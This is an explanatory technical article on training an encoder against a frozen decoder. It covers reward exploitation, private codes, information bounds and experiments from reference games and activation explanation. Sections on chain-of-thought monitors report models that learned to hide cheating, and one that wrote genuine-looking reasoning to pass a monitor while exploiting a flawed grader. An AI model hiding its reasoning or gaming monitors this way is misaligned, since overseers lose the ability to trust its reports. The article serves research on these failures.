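# Training an encoder against a frozen decoder: how the decoder is exploited and how to limit it

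## The set-up: an encoder, a message and a decoder that is held fixed

One way to teach a model to put information into words is to score its messages by what a second model can recover from them. The first model, the encoder, receives a state, such as a picture or a vector of numbers, and writes a message about it. The second model, the decoder, estimates the state from the message alone. The encoder's reward is the decoder score, usually the log-probability that the decoder gives to the true state after reading the message. This method is attractive because nobody has to write model answers or grade messages by hand. A decoder is frozen if its weights stay the same throughout the encoder's training.

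The standard small example is the reference game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's work on signalling and convention. Both models receive the same few images, but only the encoder's input identifies the target. The encoder writes a message, and the decoder uses it to pick the target. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) uses games with three images of coloured shapes, one target and two distractors. The decoder turns the message and each image into vectors, takes the dot product of the message vector with each image vector, and converts the three products into probabilities. Wang and colleagues first trained the decoder on correct English captions, then froze it and trained the encoder on separate games with the loss −log D(target | message), where D is the decoder's probability.

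Suppose the target is a red circle, shown with a red square and a blue circle. "The red shape" fits two of the three images, so a sensible decoder gives the target a probability of about 0.5, a score of ln 0.5 = −0.69. "The red circle" might get 0.95, a score of −0.05. A blind guess among the three would score −1.10. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a coarser reward, giving the encoder +1 if the decoder picks the right one of two cartoon scenes and −1 if it does not.

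The same arrangement also appears outside such games. In image description, *CapRL* (2025) rewards a captioning model when a language model with no access to the picture can answer multiple-choice questions about it from the caption. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train an encoder to describe a model's internal activations (the vectors a network computes on the way from input to output) in text and a decoder to rebuild them from the description. Their decoder is therefore not held fixed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's written reasoning when a second model, standing in for a human reader, can use it to predict how the first will answer a changed question. This reward is based on simulatability, the idea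 that an explanation is good if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts the same idea.

### How the encoder learns

Neural network training usually uses differentiation to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The error cannot be differentiated through the encoder's message to the decoder, because the message consists of discrete words, which cannot change by tiny amounts. The encoder's weights affect the score only through the probability of sampling each message.

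So the training goes by trial. The encoder samples a message, the decoder scores it, and the update makes messages that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. The oldest form of this policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, moves the encoder's weights along

average over sampled messages of (score − baseline) × ∇ log π(message | state),

where π is the encoder's distribution over messages and the baseline is some typical score. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, took a running average of past rewards as the baseline. GRPO, a more recent variant common in work on activation explanations, samples a group of messages for the same state and compares each with the group's average; the groups have eight messages in the runs of Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

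If the encoder in the game above starts out writing "the red shape" 80% of the time and "the red circle" 20%, its average score is about −0.56. Relative to that average, "the red shape" scores −0.13 and "the red circle" +0.51, so the update shifts probability towards "the red circle". Only messages that the encoder samples can gain probability this way, so an encoder that starts as a model of ordinary English will sample ordinary sentences first and strange ones later, if at all.

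Wang and colleagues instead used the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces each hard choice of a word with a weighted blend of words during training so that derivatives can pass through the decoder. The objective is the same, but the updates use the decoder's weights as well as the scores it returns, which should make quirks in those weights easier to find.

The encoder before reward training is called the reference policy, and many training recipes add a penalty for moving away from it. The distance is usually measured by KL divergence, which is the average, over the messages the encoder now writes, of the log of the ratio of each message's new probability to its old one. If the encoder in the example goes from writing "the red circle" 20% of the time to 80%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼ ≈ 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If nothing has changed, it is zero. In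 activation explanation, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the penalty compares the encoder's distribution over next tokens with the one it had after a first, supervised stage of training, so the encoder is penalized for moving away from its initial writing style even when doing so raises the reward.

### Why joint training permits a private code

If the decoder also trains, its side of the job is easier because it can learn from pairs of messages and true states by ordinary supervised learning. It adjusts to whichever states the encoder's current messages accompany, and nothing in the joint objective refers to English.

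*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) reduces the problem to two observations and two messages. The encoder observes a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the decoder then pushes a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so an encoder and decoder that have swapped the meanings of the two phrases earn as much as a pair that keeps the English meanings.

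Whether a pair ends up with the English meanings or the swapped ones depends on where it starts. Let *a* be the probability that the encoder uses the phrases in their English sense and *b* the probability that the decoder does. The expected reward is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so gradient ascent changes *a* in proportion to *b* − ½ and *b* in proportion to *a* − ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that if *a* + *b* is below 1 at the start, the meanings end up swapped. For example, a decoder with some prior training in English might start at *b* = 0.6 and a poor encoder at *a* = 0.3. At first the encoder improves slightly. But the decoder adapts to the encoder faster than the encoder adapts to it, so *b* drops below ½, and both probabilities then fall to zero. The reward reaches its maximum of 1, even though "push red" now means blue. Pretraining the decoder on human language did not preserve the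 English meanings, because the decoder was still being trained.

This game has one parameter per player, and a pair that starts with both parameters above one half keeps using English. Larger games leave more room for a private code, which can consist of perfectly good sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues ran one experiment in which the encoder could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image, so every message was fluent and true. In one test case it chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both images, so a person could only guess, yet the decoder picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues explain that the two models had formed a pact in which the phrase stood for something beyond its meaning, perhaps a yellow hat or perhaps a difference in pixel brightness.

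Dingeto (2026) provides more systematic evidence in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which trained small encoder–decoder pairs to explain activations in a synthetic setting where the true content of every activation is known. The pairs began with supervised training on correct descriptions, but in all five runs of the standard recipe they came to use false phrases as codes, meaning that the decoder's reconstruction depended on a phrase even though its claim was untrue. Dingeto then replaced the decoder with one that had no previous exposure to the pair's messages. Where codes had formed, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while true claims continued to affect it. This contrast makes the result convincing, because a decoder that was simply worse would have made less use of the true claims too.

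Joint training does not always produce such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw none in their main runs, which used a supervised start and a KL penalty. But some early runs without the supervised start degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising.

### What freezing fixes and what it leaves open

Freezing the decoder seems to be the direct way to prevent the drift. If *b* is fixed at 0.6 in the equations above, *a* rises from any starting value, and the encoder ends up using both phrases in their English sense. However, the reward reaches only 0.6, compared with 1 for the drifting pair, because a mediocre decoder limits how well the encoder can do.

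In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained a model to bargain in English over books, hats and balls with a partner model that they held fixed, because updating both had led to divergence from human language. Lazaridou and colleagues likewise expected less drift if the decoder was trained on human captions and then frozen. In a recent text-only version, *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to summarize a passage for a frozen decoder, which must answer a question from the summary alone. They froze the decoder to imitate a language learner talking to a mature speaker, and they see protection against drift as an added benefit. The decoder cannot adapt to new ways the encoder uses words, so words keep the meaning this decoder gives them.

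But the meaning the decoder assigns to a message matches the human one only where its training data constrained it, which is a small region of the possible messages. Wang and colleagues trained their models on 15,000 games each, with captions drawn from a vocabulary of about 15 tokens. In their harder condition, the encoder could send messages of up to ten tokens from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of some 51,000, which allows around 10⁴⁷ messages. For every one of them, the decoder must divide its probability among three images, and nothing in its training pushes it to divide evenly when the message is nonsense.

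A decoder is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives its first choice 90% on each of a hundred messages, it should be right about 90 times. If it is right only 50 times, it is badly overconfident. Wang and colleagues trace the trouble in their experiments to poor calibration on off-distribution messages, where the decoder is highly confident even though the messages are unlike any it was trained on. Training gives the encoder no reason to avoid such messages. If the decoder assigns 99% to the red circle after reading a string of unrelated tokens, but 95% after reading "the red circle", the encoder gets a higher reward for sending the unrelated tokens.

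Stöpler and colleagues acknowledge that drift can still occur with a frozen decoder if the encoder exploits statistical anomalies in it. The four encoders that Lazaridou and colleagues retrained against a frozen decoder all did better with it than with people. Reward training had a similar effect on the bargaining models. Their average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen partner they trained with, but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. Odd language may not be the main cause of that drop. People reached a deal with the reward-trained model less often (67% of the time, down from 77%), which could simply be a response to hard bargaining.

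### Co-adaptation, exploitation and a stale decoder

It is easy to mistake one kind of failure for another here, and the remedies differ.

Co-adaptation requires both the encoder and the decoder to learn, so freezing either one rules it out. When both learn, they can develop an odd meaning for a message together during training, as with Mike's hat.

Exploitation happens while the decoder's weights are fixed. The decoder's odd reading of a message is an accident of how it generalises to messages it did not see in training. That reading already existed when the decoder finished training, and the encoder's search found it. The resulting messages need not be gibberish. *CapRL* notes that captioning models trained against learned reward models pick up habits such as excessive length or brevity, because the reward model happens to score them highly. Exploitation and co-adaptation both produce excellent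 results with the training decoder and poor results with people or with a held-out decoder, one trained separately that gives the encoder no reward, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the decoder was learning.

A frozen decoder becomes less reliable when the states themselves change, even if nobody is optimizing against it. In the reference game, this would happen if someone replaced the drawings with photographs after the decoder had finished training. With activations, it happens whenever developers update the model under study. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the simplest kind of decoder, a linear probe that reads a yes-or-no property directly from an activation, with no message in between. Fine-tuning the underlying model made frozen probes markedly worse in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which only stores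 the weights at lower precision, did so in 1 to 3%. Realigning the new activations to the old ones, with a mapping fitted without labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it, which shows that the information had moved but was still there. Dingeto found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps of the underlying model, and that they also recovered after realignment.

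How quickly a decoder becomes outdated seems to depend on what it has to recover. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that encoder–decoder pairs trained on one model work nearly as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. This result conflicts less with Duan's than it appears to, because it is based on the share of variance explained across the whole activation, which a small shift barely changes. A probe depends on a single direction and can fail when that direction changes.

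The decoder score is the easiest way to tell exploitation from staleness during a training run, because exploitation raises it and staleness normally lowers it. Refitting the decoder is the natural fix for staleness, but refitting it on the current encoder's messages lets it learn from them, which makes co-adaptation possible again.

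## What a frozen decoder's score measures

The decoder score is an average log-probability, and a value such as −0.05 means little by itself. Adding a constant turns it into a lower bound on the information the messages carry about the states. This bound holds for any messages, which makes it dependable but also limits its use, because a string of nonsense can carry as much information as a sentence.

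### The identity behind the score

Let S be the state and M the message that the encoder writes about it. After reading the message, the frozen decoder gives the state a probability q(S|M). The correct probability is the true posterior, p(S|M), which depends only on the encoder and on how often each state occurs. For example, suppose red circles and red squares are equally common, and the encoder sends "the red shape" equally often for each and never for anything else. The true posterior probability of a red circle after that message is then one half.

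To relate the two, write log q(S|M) as log p(S|M) minus the log of the ratio p(S|M)/q(S|M), and average over states and messages. The average of log p(S|M) is −H(S|M), where H(S|M) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for a reader who knows the encoder's habits perfectly. The average log ratio is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the decoder's reading. Adding H(S), the uncertainty before any message arrives, gives

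E[log q(S|M)] + H(S) = I(S;M) − E[KL(p(S|M) ‖ q(S|M))].

The left side is the decoder score plus a constant, H(S). With three equally likely images, H(S) is ln 3 = 1.10 nats, so adding it raises the score for blind guessing from −1.10 to 0 and an average score of −0.05 to 1.05. On the right, I(S;M) is the mutual information, H(S) − H(S|M). It is zero if the encoder's messages are independent of the states, and it equals H(S) if each message is sent for only one state. The last term is the penalty for misreading, which grows with the distance between what a message indicates, given how this encoder uses it, and how the decoder interprets it.

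A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed the mutual information. In *The IM Algorithm* (2003), Barber and Agakov proposed this bound as a training objective for encoders because the mutual information itself is usually too hard to compute. They proved that the bound is exact when q equals p, and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the gap as the expected KL divergence. Barber and Agakov recommend alternating between improving the encoder with the decoder fixed and refitting the decoder with the encoder fixed. Training against a frozen decoder repeats only the encoder step.

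Rewards that look different are often the same score. Barber and Agakov show that if the decoder's estimate is a Gaussian with constant variance, maximizing the bound means minimizing the squared error of the reconstruction. Activation explanation rewards the encoder for reducing this error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also train the decoder, but each encoder update treats the current decoder as fixed, so the identity applies to every step of their training too.

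Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, prove versions of this result for accuracy rewards and for games in which the decoder chooses among candidates. In a game with candidates, only information about which candidate is the target counts. A perfect score with three images therefore shows only that the message separates the target from two distractors, which takes 1.10 nats of information, and the message may still describe the image poorly.

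### What the guarantee covers

If the score plus H(S) is 0.6 nats, the messages carry at least 0.6 nats of information about the states. The encoder therefore cannot get a high average score with messages that carry no information about the states.

This guarantee applies to the average over states, so a single message can still score well by luck. A decoder that answers "red circle" with 99% confidence every time gets −0.01 whenever the target is a red circle. If it splits the remaining 1% evenly, it gets −5.3 on each of the other two images, and its average of −3.5 is far worse than blind guessing. An average over a small sample can also be too high by chance, so a reliable score requires an average over many fresh states.

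A high score guarantees that the messages are informative, but a low score can mean either that they are uninformative or that the decoder reads them badly. The sum can even be negative, and Barber and Agakov left a few trials out of one of their plots for this reason.

The score can also rise without the encoder transmitting more information, because it rises when the misreading term shrinks. An encoder that maximizes the score therefore transmits what its decoder can use, even if another encoding would preserve more information. Barber and Agakov give the example of a cloud of points that the encoder must compress to a single number per point. Principal component analysis, the standard method of linear compression, projects the points onto a vertical line, which leaves a good deal of uncertainty about where each point was. Projecting them onto a horizontal line would leave none, but principal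 component analysis corresponds to a linear decoder with squared error, and that decoder cannot use the information the horizontal projection preserves.

### The best response to a frozen decoder

Because q is frozen, the score log q(s|m) for each state s and message m is fixed before the encoder's training begins. The encoder's best response is to send, for each state, the message to which the decoder gives that state the highest probability. This choice doesn't depend on the message's grammar or length, or on how a person would understand it. Training rarely reaches the best response, because the encoder learns only from messages it samples and a KL penalty can discourage strange ones, but the reward always pushes the encoder toward it.

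In this example, two states are equally likely, and the encoder has a plain word and a nonsense token for each. Either the words or the tokens can identify the state unambiguously. The table gives the probability each reader assigns to the true state and the information each recovers, which is ln 2 plus the natural log of that probability.

| | Plain words | Nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the messages | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
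| Decoder's probability for the true state | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Information the decoder recovers | 0.588 nats | 0.683 nats |
| Person's probability for the true state | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Information a person recovers | 0.642 nats | 0 |

Reward training changes this encoder's messages from plain words to nonsense. The decoder score rises by 0.095 nats, entirely because the misreading term falls from 0.105 to 0.010. The messages carry the same amount of information as before, but a person can no longer understand any of it.

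The bound holds throughout, but how well the decoder reads a message doesn't establish how well a person would. The identity also applies to a human reader, with the person's probabilities in place of q. The misreading term is then the person's, and it is 0.051 nats for the plain words and 0.693 nats for the nonsense. This term is related to the decoder's misreading term only insofar as the decoder resembles the person.

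In this example, the encoder can gain at most 0.105 nats by abandoning plain language, because that is the decoder's loss on the plain words. Had the decoder given those words 0.99 as well, the nonsense tokens would have offered no advantage. A decoder that reads ordinary messages poorly therefore creates a larger incentive to abandon them. The limit on the encoder's gain does not limit the harm to a human reader, since even a tiny gain in score can lead the encoder to switch to messages that people cannot read at all.

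### Why the decoder's confidence can look justified

Forecasting research has long split scores in a similar way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) divides a forecast's expected score into the uncertainty of the outcome, resolution (how well the forecasts separate different outcomes), and reliability (how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds a term for information lost when a detailed input is compressed into a forecast, and shows that these distances are KL divergences under the log score.

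A decoder's misreading therefore has two sources. The decoder may be poorly calibrated, or it may respond the same way to messages that the encoder uses differently. The person who reads the nonsense tokens has only the second problem. They give each state 50% and are right half the time, so they are perfectly calibrated, but they respond the same way to both tokens and lose the whole 0.693 nats.

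The decoder assigns 99% probability to states that turn out to be true every time, which makes it slightly underconfident. The same decoder can also show the severe overconfidence that Wang and colleagues measured on off-distribution messages. Before the encoder trains, a nonsense token has no connection to either state, so 99% confidence in one of them is baseless. The encoder then learns to send the token for exactly the state to which the decoder already assigned 99%, which makes the confidence correct. Calibration measured on the trained encoder's own messages can therefore look excellent in exactly the runs where exploitation has gone furthest.

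### High scores without readable claims

In activation explanation experiments, decoders have been able to use information that people cannot. These decoders were trained together with their encoders, so co-adaptation may be the cause, but the identity holds however the decoder was trained.

The clearest comparison is in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), which trained two encoder–decoder pairs on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The pairs differed only in the descriptions used for supervised training before reward training. The first pair learned from guesses by the language model Claude about what the activations represented, and the second from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reward training, the first pair explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the second 68%. Yet a lenient automated judge rated 99.3%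 of the second encoder's claims implausible. The first encoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reward training, while its score rose.

One proposed explanation is that the descriptions nearly always quote the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a decent reconstruction. Another is that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the decoder has learned to use. The experiment covers only one small model, and the encoder for the larger model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied did better. 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, though only 24% of its claims about details were. But that encoder and its decoder had a lower reconstruction score, 61%, so the encoder with the higher score was the less believable of the two.

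Dingeto tested individual claims in the explanations of a publicly released encoder, also for a Qwen2.5-7B model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Dingeto then replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and ran the decoder again. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present in a control, the same kind of test detected it only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject of the text. The explanations could therefore be right about the subject and wrong about nearly every detail.

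A reader may also need information that barely affects the score. Bazzani and Mossing tracked twelve training runs by testing what an auditor could learn from the explanations. Results on every test improved during the first 100 updates. After that, the explanations became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a mathematics problem and for dating a piece of historical prose, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction displaced ones useful to auditors. This can happen even if people read every word correctly, because the score rewards any information that lowers the reconstruction error, whether or not a reader wants it.

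### When the reward depends on the decoder's verdict

The guarantee against empty messages holds only if the reward depends on comparing the decoder's conclusion with the true state. Many rewards do, including those in the reference games and in *CapRL*, where the questions about the picture have known answers. Other rewards depend only on what the decoder concludes. The bargaining model of Lewis and colleagues earned points for the deal its partner accepted, whether or not the partner had understood anything correctly. Similarly, when a reward model grades answers, there is no true state to check its grades against.

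Suppose the encoder in the two-state example is rewarded with log q(A|M), the log-probability that the decoder gives to state A, whichever state is true. The encoder does best by always sending A's nonsense token. The reward plus ln 2 is then 0.683 nats, as high as before, but the messages carry no information about the state. Scoring the log-probability of the true state instead would reveal this, because the score would be the average of ln 0.99 and ln 0.01, which is −2.31, or −1.61 after adding ln 2.

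If the reward depends on the true state, a misreading lowers it, so training favours messages that the decoder reads correctly. Any misreading in the encoder's favour raises a reward that depends only on the decoder's verdict, and training will push the encoder to cause more of them.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of reward for the same decoder, a fixed language model used as a monitor. The monitor reads the reasoning that another model writes before its answer and judges whether the answer cheats. Under one scheme, the reasoning model gets +1 when the monitor's judgement is correct and −1 when it is wrong. Anwar and colleagues note that maximizing this reward is equivalent to maximizing the information about cheating that the monitor can extract. But the scheme requires knowing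 which answers cheat, and a developer who knew that would need a monitor less.

The other scheme rewards the reasoning model when the monitor finds nothing suspicious. Anwar and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, with a flawed grader that gave any negative number the same reward as the correct answer. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The reward encouraged the model to pass the monitor, and nothing in it penalized wrong judgements by the monitor.

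Anwar and colleagues also prove that a fixed monitor's accuracy differs from an ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε is the misreading term, the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities and the fixed monitor's. A verdict reward does not stop the encoder from increasing ε, so a monitor's good accuracy before training is weak evidence that it will be accurate afterwards.

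### Information and co-adaptation in Lewis games

Rita and colleagues used the identity to study what happens when the encoder and decoder both learn. Their loss is the decoder score with its sign reversed, and it splits into two parts:

loss = H(S|M) + E[KL(p(S|M) ‖ q(S|M))].

H(S|M) is the information loss, which is zero when every message refers to a single object. The KL term is the co-adaptation loss, which is zero when the decoder interprets messages exactly as the encoder uses them. The encoder's choice of messages affects both losses, but the decoder can reduce only the co-adaptation loss.

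In Rita and colleagues' main experiments, each object has six attributes with ten possible values each, and the encoder describes it in up to ten symbols that initially have no meaning. Training uses 4,000 of the million possible objects. To measure the two losses separately, they froze the encoder and its original decoder, then trained a new decoder from scratch on the encoder's messages until it stopped improving. The new decoder's loss estimates the information loss, and the original decoder's loss minus that estimate is the co-adaptation loss.

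The information loss soon fell to about zero on the training objects and on unseen ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose without limit on the unseen ones. So the encoder's language was unambiguous for both sets of objects, and the overfitting was in how the decoder interpreted it.

Removing the co-adaptation loss from the encoder's objective can make generalization worse. When Rita and colleagues raised the loss's weight from zero to its standard value, generalization to unseen objects improved by 15 percentage points. They measured this with another, separately trained decoder, so the improvement must come from the messages themselves. The likely reason is that an encoder can be unambiguous while giving each object an arbitrary name, but it does better with a regular system when a decoder must also interpret its messages correctly.

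Keeping the pressure on the encoder to be understood while preventing the decoder from overfitting helped most. Rita and colleagues restarted the decoder after every encoder update and stopped training it when it no longer improved on a validation set. Generalization rose from 0.58 under ordinary joint training to 0.95. Regularizing the decoder with a method that took less compute reached 0.87, while regularizing only the encoder reached 0.62. In a game with photographs of faces, with 1% of the training images, the score on unseen images also rose, from 0.39 to 0.69.

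The languages in these games started from scratch, so a better score means that a new decoder can learn the language more easily, not that a person could read it.

### What the split becomes when only the encoder moves

Freezing the decoder doesn't change the information loss, but it means that only the encoder can adapt to reduce the co-adaptation loss. In joint training, the decoder reduces much of this loss by learning how the encoder uses each message, and the pressure on the encoder fades as the decoder learns. A frozen decoder can't learn, so the encoder can reduce this loss only by using messages the way the decoder already interprets them.

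This pressure accounts for both the benefit of freezing and its main risk. It kept "push red" from coming to mean blue in the earlier example, but it trains the encoder just as readily to use the decoder's accidental interpretations of off-distribution messages. The loss is lower wherever the encoder and decoder agree on what a message means, whether that is its ordinary meaning or an accidental one.

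In Rita and colleagues' games, decoders overfitted to the current encoder's messages. A frozen decoder cannot do this because it never trains on those messages, but it may already have overfitted to its own training captions. An overfitted decoder in the games led the encoder to a worse language, even when the language was measured with a fresh decoder, so an overfitted frozen decoder would probably do the same.

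*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer form of freezing, in which a single model is both encoder and decoder. The model writes out its reasoning, which is the message, and then acts as the decoder by producing an output from it. The reward is the log-probability of the output given the reasoning, minus the log of the output's average probability under other samples of reasoning for the same prompt. The subtraction is needed because the "state" is now the model's own output, so H(S) is no longer constant. Otherwise, the model could raise its score by producing outputs that are easy to predict without any reasoning.

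Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to stop it from inventing a private code between its reasoning and its outputs. They acknowledge that the model can still choose different reasoning. An encoder has the same freedom against a fully frozen decoder.

They tested the method on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. A separate frozen monitor, which gave no reward, initially caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the information reward alone, it caught 54.5% but also raised false alarms on 20.1% of the honest solutions. With the penalty, it caught 37.4% and raised false alarms on 3.9%, and 48.6% of the programs really worked, compared with 20.7% without the penalty. The penalty, which holds the decoder stage near its starting point, preserved more of the model's competence and made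 the monitor's alarms more trustworthy. The experiment is weaker evidence about private codes, because an outside monitor could read much of the reasoning even in the runs without the penalty.

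## Experiments in which an encoder exploited a fixed decoder

In the two-state example, the encoder switched from plain words to nonsense tokens and gained a tenth of a nat. Wang and colleagues observed the same switch in real training runs. Their experiments are the clearest case of exploitation because the two conditions they compared differ only in vocabulary.

### A vocabulary of 15 tokens and one of 51,000

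The games come from ShapeWorld, a program that generates pictures of coloured shapes with matching captions. Every decoder, whether it supplied the reward or was used only for testing, picked the target from correct captions at least 92% of the time. The encoder was a small recurrent network that had no previous training in language and made 100 passes over its training games. It could use only the 15 tokens found in the captions in one condition, and GPT-2's whole vocabulary in the other. The figures below are averages over ten runs, and a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

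| | 15 tokens | About 51,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Own decoder, training games | 99% | 98% |
| Own decoder, new games | 90% | 94% |
| Held-out decoder, training games | 80% | 37% |
| Held-out decoder, new games | 80% | 36% |
| Share of tokens that belong to the captions' vocabulary | 100% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the encoder's messages were almost useless to any decoder except its own. But it had learned to describe new images consistently, and in new games with its own decoder it did better than the encoder limited to 15 tokens. Testing on fresh data, the usual way to catch overfitting, would therefore have favoured the encoder that exploited its decoder.

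The likely mechanism is that training a decoder only on the captions doesn't adjust its vectors for tokens that never appear in them, so those vectors keep their initial random values. One of them may happen to lie close to the decoder's vector for red circles, and the encoder can learn to use that token. A held-out decoder started from different random values, so the same token has a different meaning or no meaning in that decoder.

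Restricting the vocabulary to words like "red" and "circle" did not entirely stop the encoder from producing captions that suited its own decoder better than others. On the training games, the encoder with a 15-token vocabulary scored 99% with its own decoder but 80% with held-out decoders, even though those decoders scored at least 92% when given correct captions.

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the decoder's answer, which is zero when all the probability is on one image and ln 3 when it is spread evenly over the three. A single decoder had very low entropy on messages that contained no caption words, where it should have been close to ln 3. This supports their explanation that the decoder was overconfident, but the messages came from an encoder trained against a single decoder, and that training favors messages that make the decoder confident. Random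 nonsense might have produced less confidence. Averaging many decoders gave more sensible uncertainty and narrowed the gap between training and held-out decoders.

### The same decoder as a test and as a reward

Wang and colleagues tested their encoders only on other decoders, while Lazaridou and colleagues also tested theirs on people, with 400 judgements for each encoder. They used 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six captions each. The encoder had to distinguish a target scene from one similar distractor, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People can do this task in plain English. When one person chose the most telling caption for another, the second person picked the target 97% of the time, compared with 81% for a random caption.

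An encoder trained from scratch together with its decoder, using 100 symbols that had no meaning at first, reached 98% accuracy with that decoder and 50% with people. The other encoders started from a captioning model that had not been trained with a reward. People given this model's most probable captions picked the correct image 78% of the time, which is the baseline for reward training.

Lazaridou and colleagues used the reward either to update the captioner or to rerank its captions. They updated it through reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and through multi-task training, which adds the ordinary captioning loss to the objective. For reranking, they left the captioner unchanged, sampled 20 captions from it, and trained a small additional model to choose one. The product-of-experts reranker scores each caption directly against the two images, while the noisy-channel reranker estimates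 which image a reader would pick after reading the caption.

Each encoder was trained twice, once together with a decoder and once against a frozen one. The frozen decoder was trained on human captions selected to share few words with the distractor's captions. It also served as a held-out test for the jointly trained encoders, so the table shows it both as a training partner and as a test.

| Encoder | Joint training: partner | Joint training: frozen decoder as test | Joint training: people | Frozen training: decoder as reward | Frozen training: people |
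|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reranker, product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Freezing the decoder raised human success by six points for reward fine-tuning, five for the product of experts and one for the noisy channel, but lowered it by three for multi-task training. If each figure is based on 400 judgements, the standard error of each difference is about three points, so none of these changes is decisive on its own, though freezing probably helped a little on average.

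Whether the reward could change the captioner mattered more. The original captioner scored 0.73 with the frozen decoder and 0.78 with people. Reward fine-tuning and multi-task training raised the decoder score to 0.81 and 0.80 respectively, while human success fell to 0.75 and 0.68. The fall to 0.75 could be chance, but the fall to 0.68 is too large to be, and combined with the higher decoder score it meets the definition of exploitation used here. Both rerankers did better with people than the original captioner, by eight and nine points. They could still choose a caption for the wrong reason, but only from captions the captioner could write.

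The table also shows that using a decoder as the reward makes it a less accurate measure of human success. When the frozen decoder was used only to test the jointly trained multi-task encoder, its score matched human success exactly, at 0.71. After an encoder of the same type was trained against it, the decoder overstated human success by 12 points. For the product of experts, the overstatement rose from zero to seven points. Reward fine-tuning is an exception, with an overstatement of eight points when the decoder was used as a test and six when it was used as a reward. Across the jointly trained encoders, the frozen decoder's scores predicted human success well, which Lazaridou and colleagues took as encouragement to use it as a reward. The multi-task result suggests that this agreement can disappear once an encoder is trained against the decoder.

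### Three kinds of drift and how to measure them

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift and propose a measure for each, since a fall in human success does not show what went wrong with the messages. They applied these measures to the jointly trained encoders.

Structural drift, a loss of fluency and grammar, was measured as the log-probability of the message under a language model that does not see the image. The captioner's messages averaged −8.6. Reward fine-tuning without a KL penalty lowered the average to −442, and one resulting message began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. With the penalty, the average was −11.8.

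Semantic drift means that the message no longer fits the target. One measure is the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that sees the image, which fell from −7.7 for the captioner to −280 without the KL penalty. Another is the share of the message's content words that occur in human captions of the same image, which fell from 0.73 to 0.33. The product-of-experts reranker showed a milder form of drift, sometimes using "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree".

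Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because a message can be fluent and true but still lead a person to a different conclusion from the decoder's, as with Mike's hat. Lazaridou and colleagues measure it as the decoder's success minus human success. In that experiment, they trained progressively more of the two models. When only the encoder's reranker learned, the decoder scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When the encoder's image network learned too, the scores were 0.92 and 0.90. When both models' image networks learned, they were 0.96 and 0.88. The other two measures could not have detected this change because every message was a genuine caption of the right image.

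The log-probability measures also penalize long messages, even ones that read well, because they add up over the words. Dividing by length can instead favor repetition, because after a few repetitions a language model assigns high probability to more of the same. In *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022), one encoder began repeating itself, and its repetitive captions scored better per word than normal ones.

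### Captions written for CLIP

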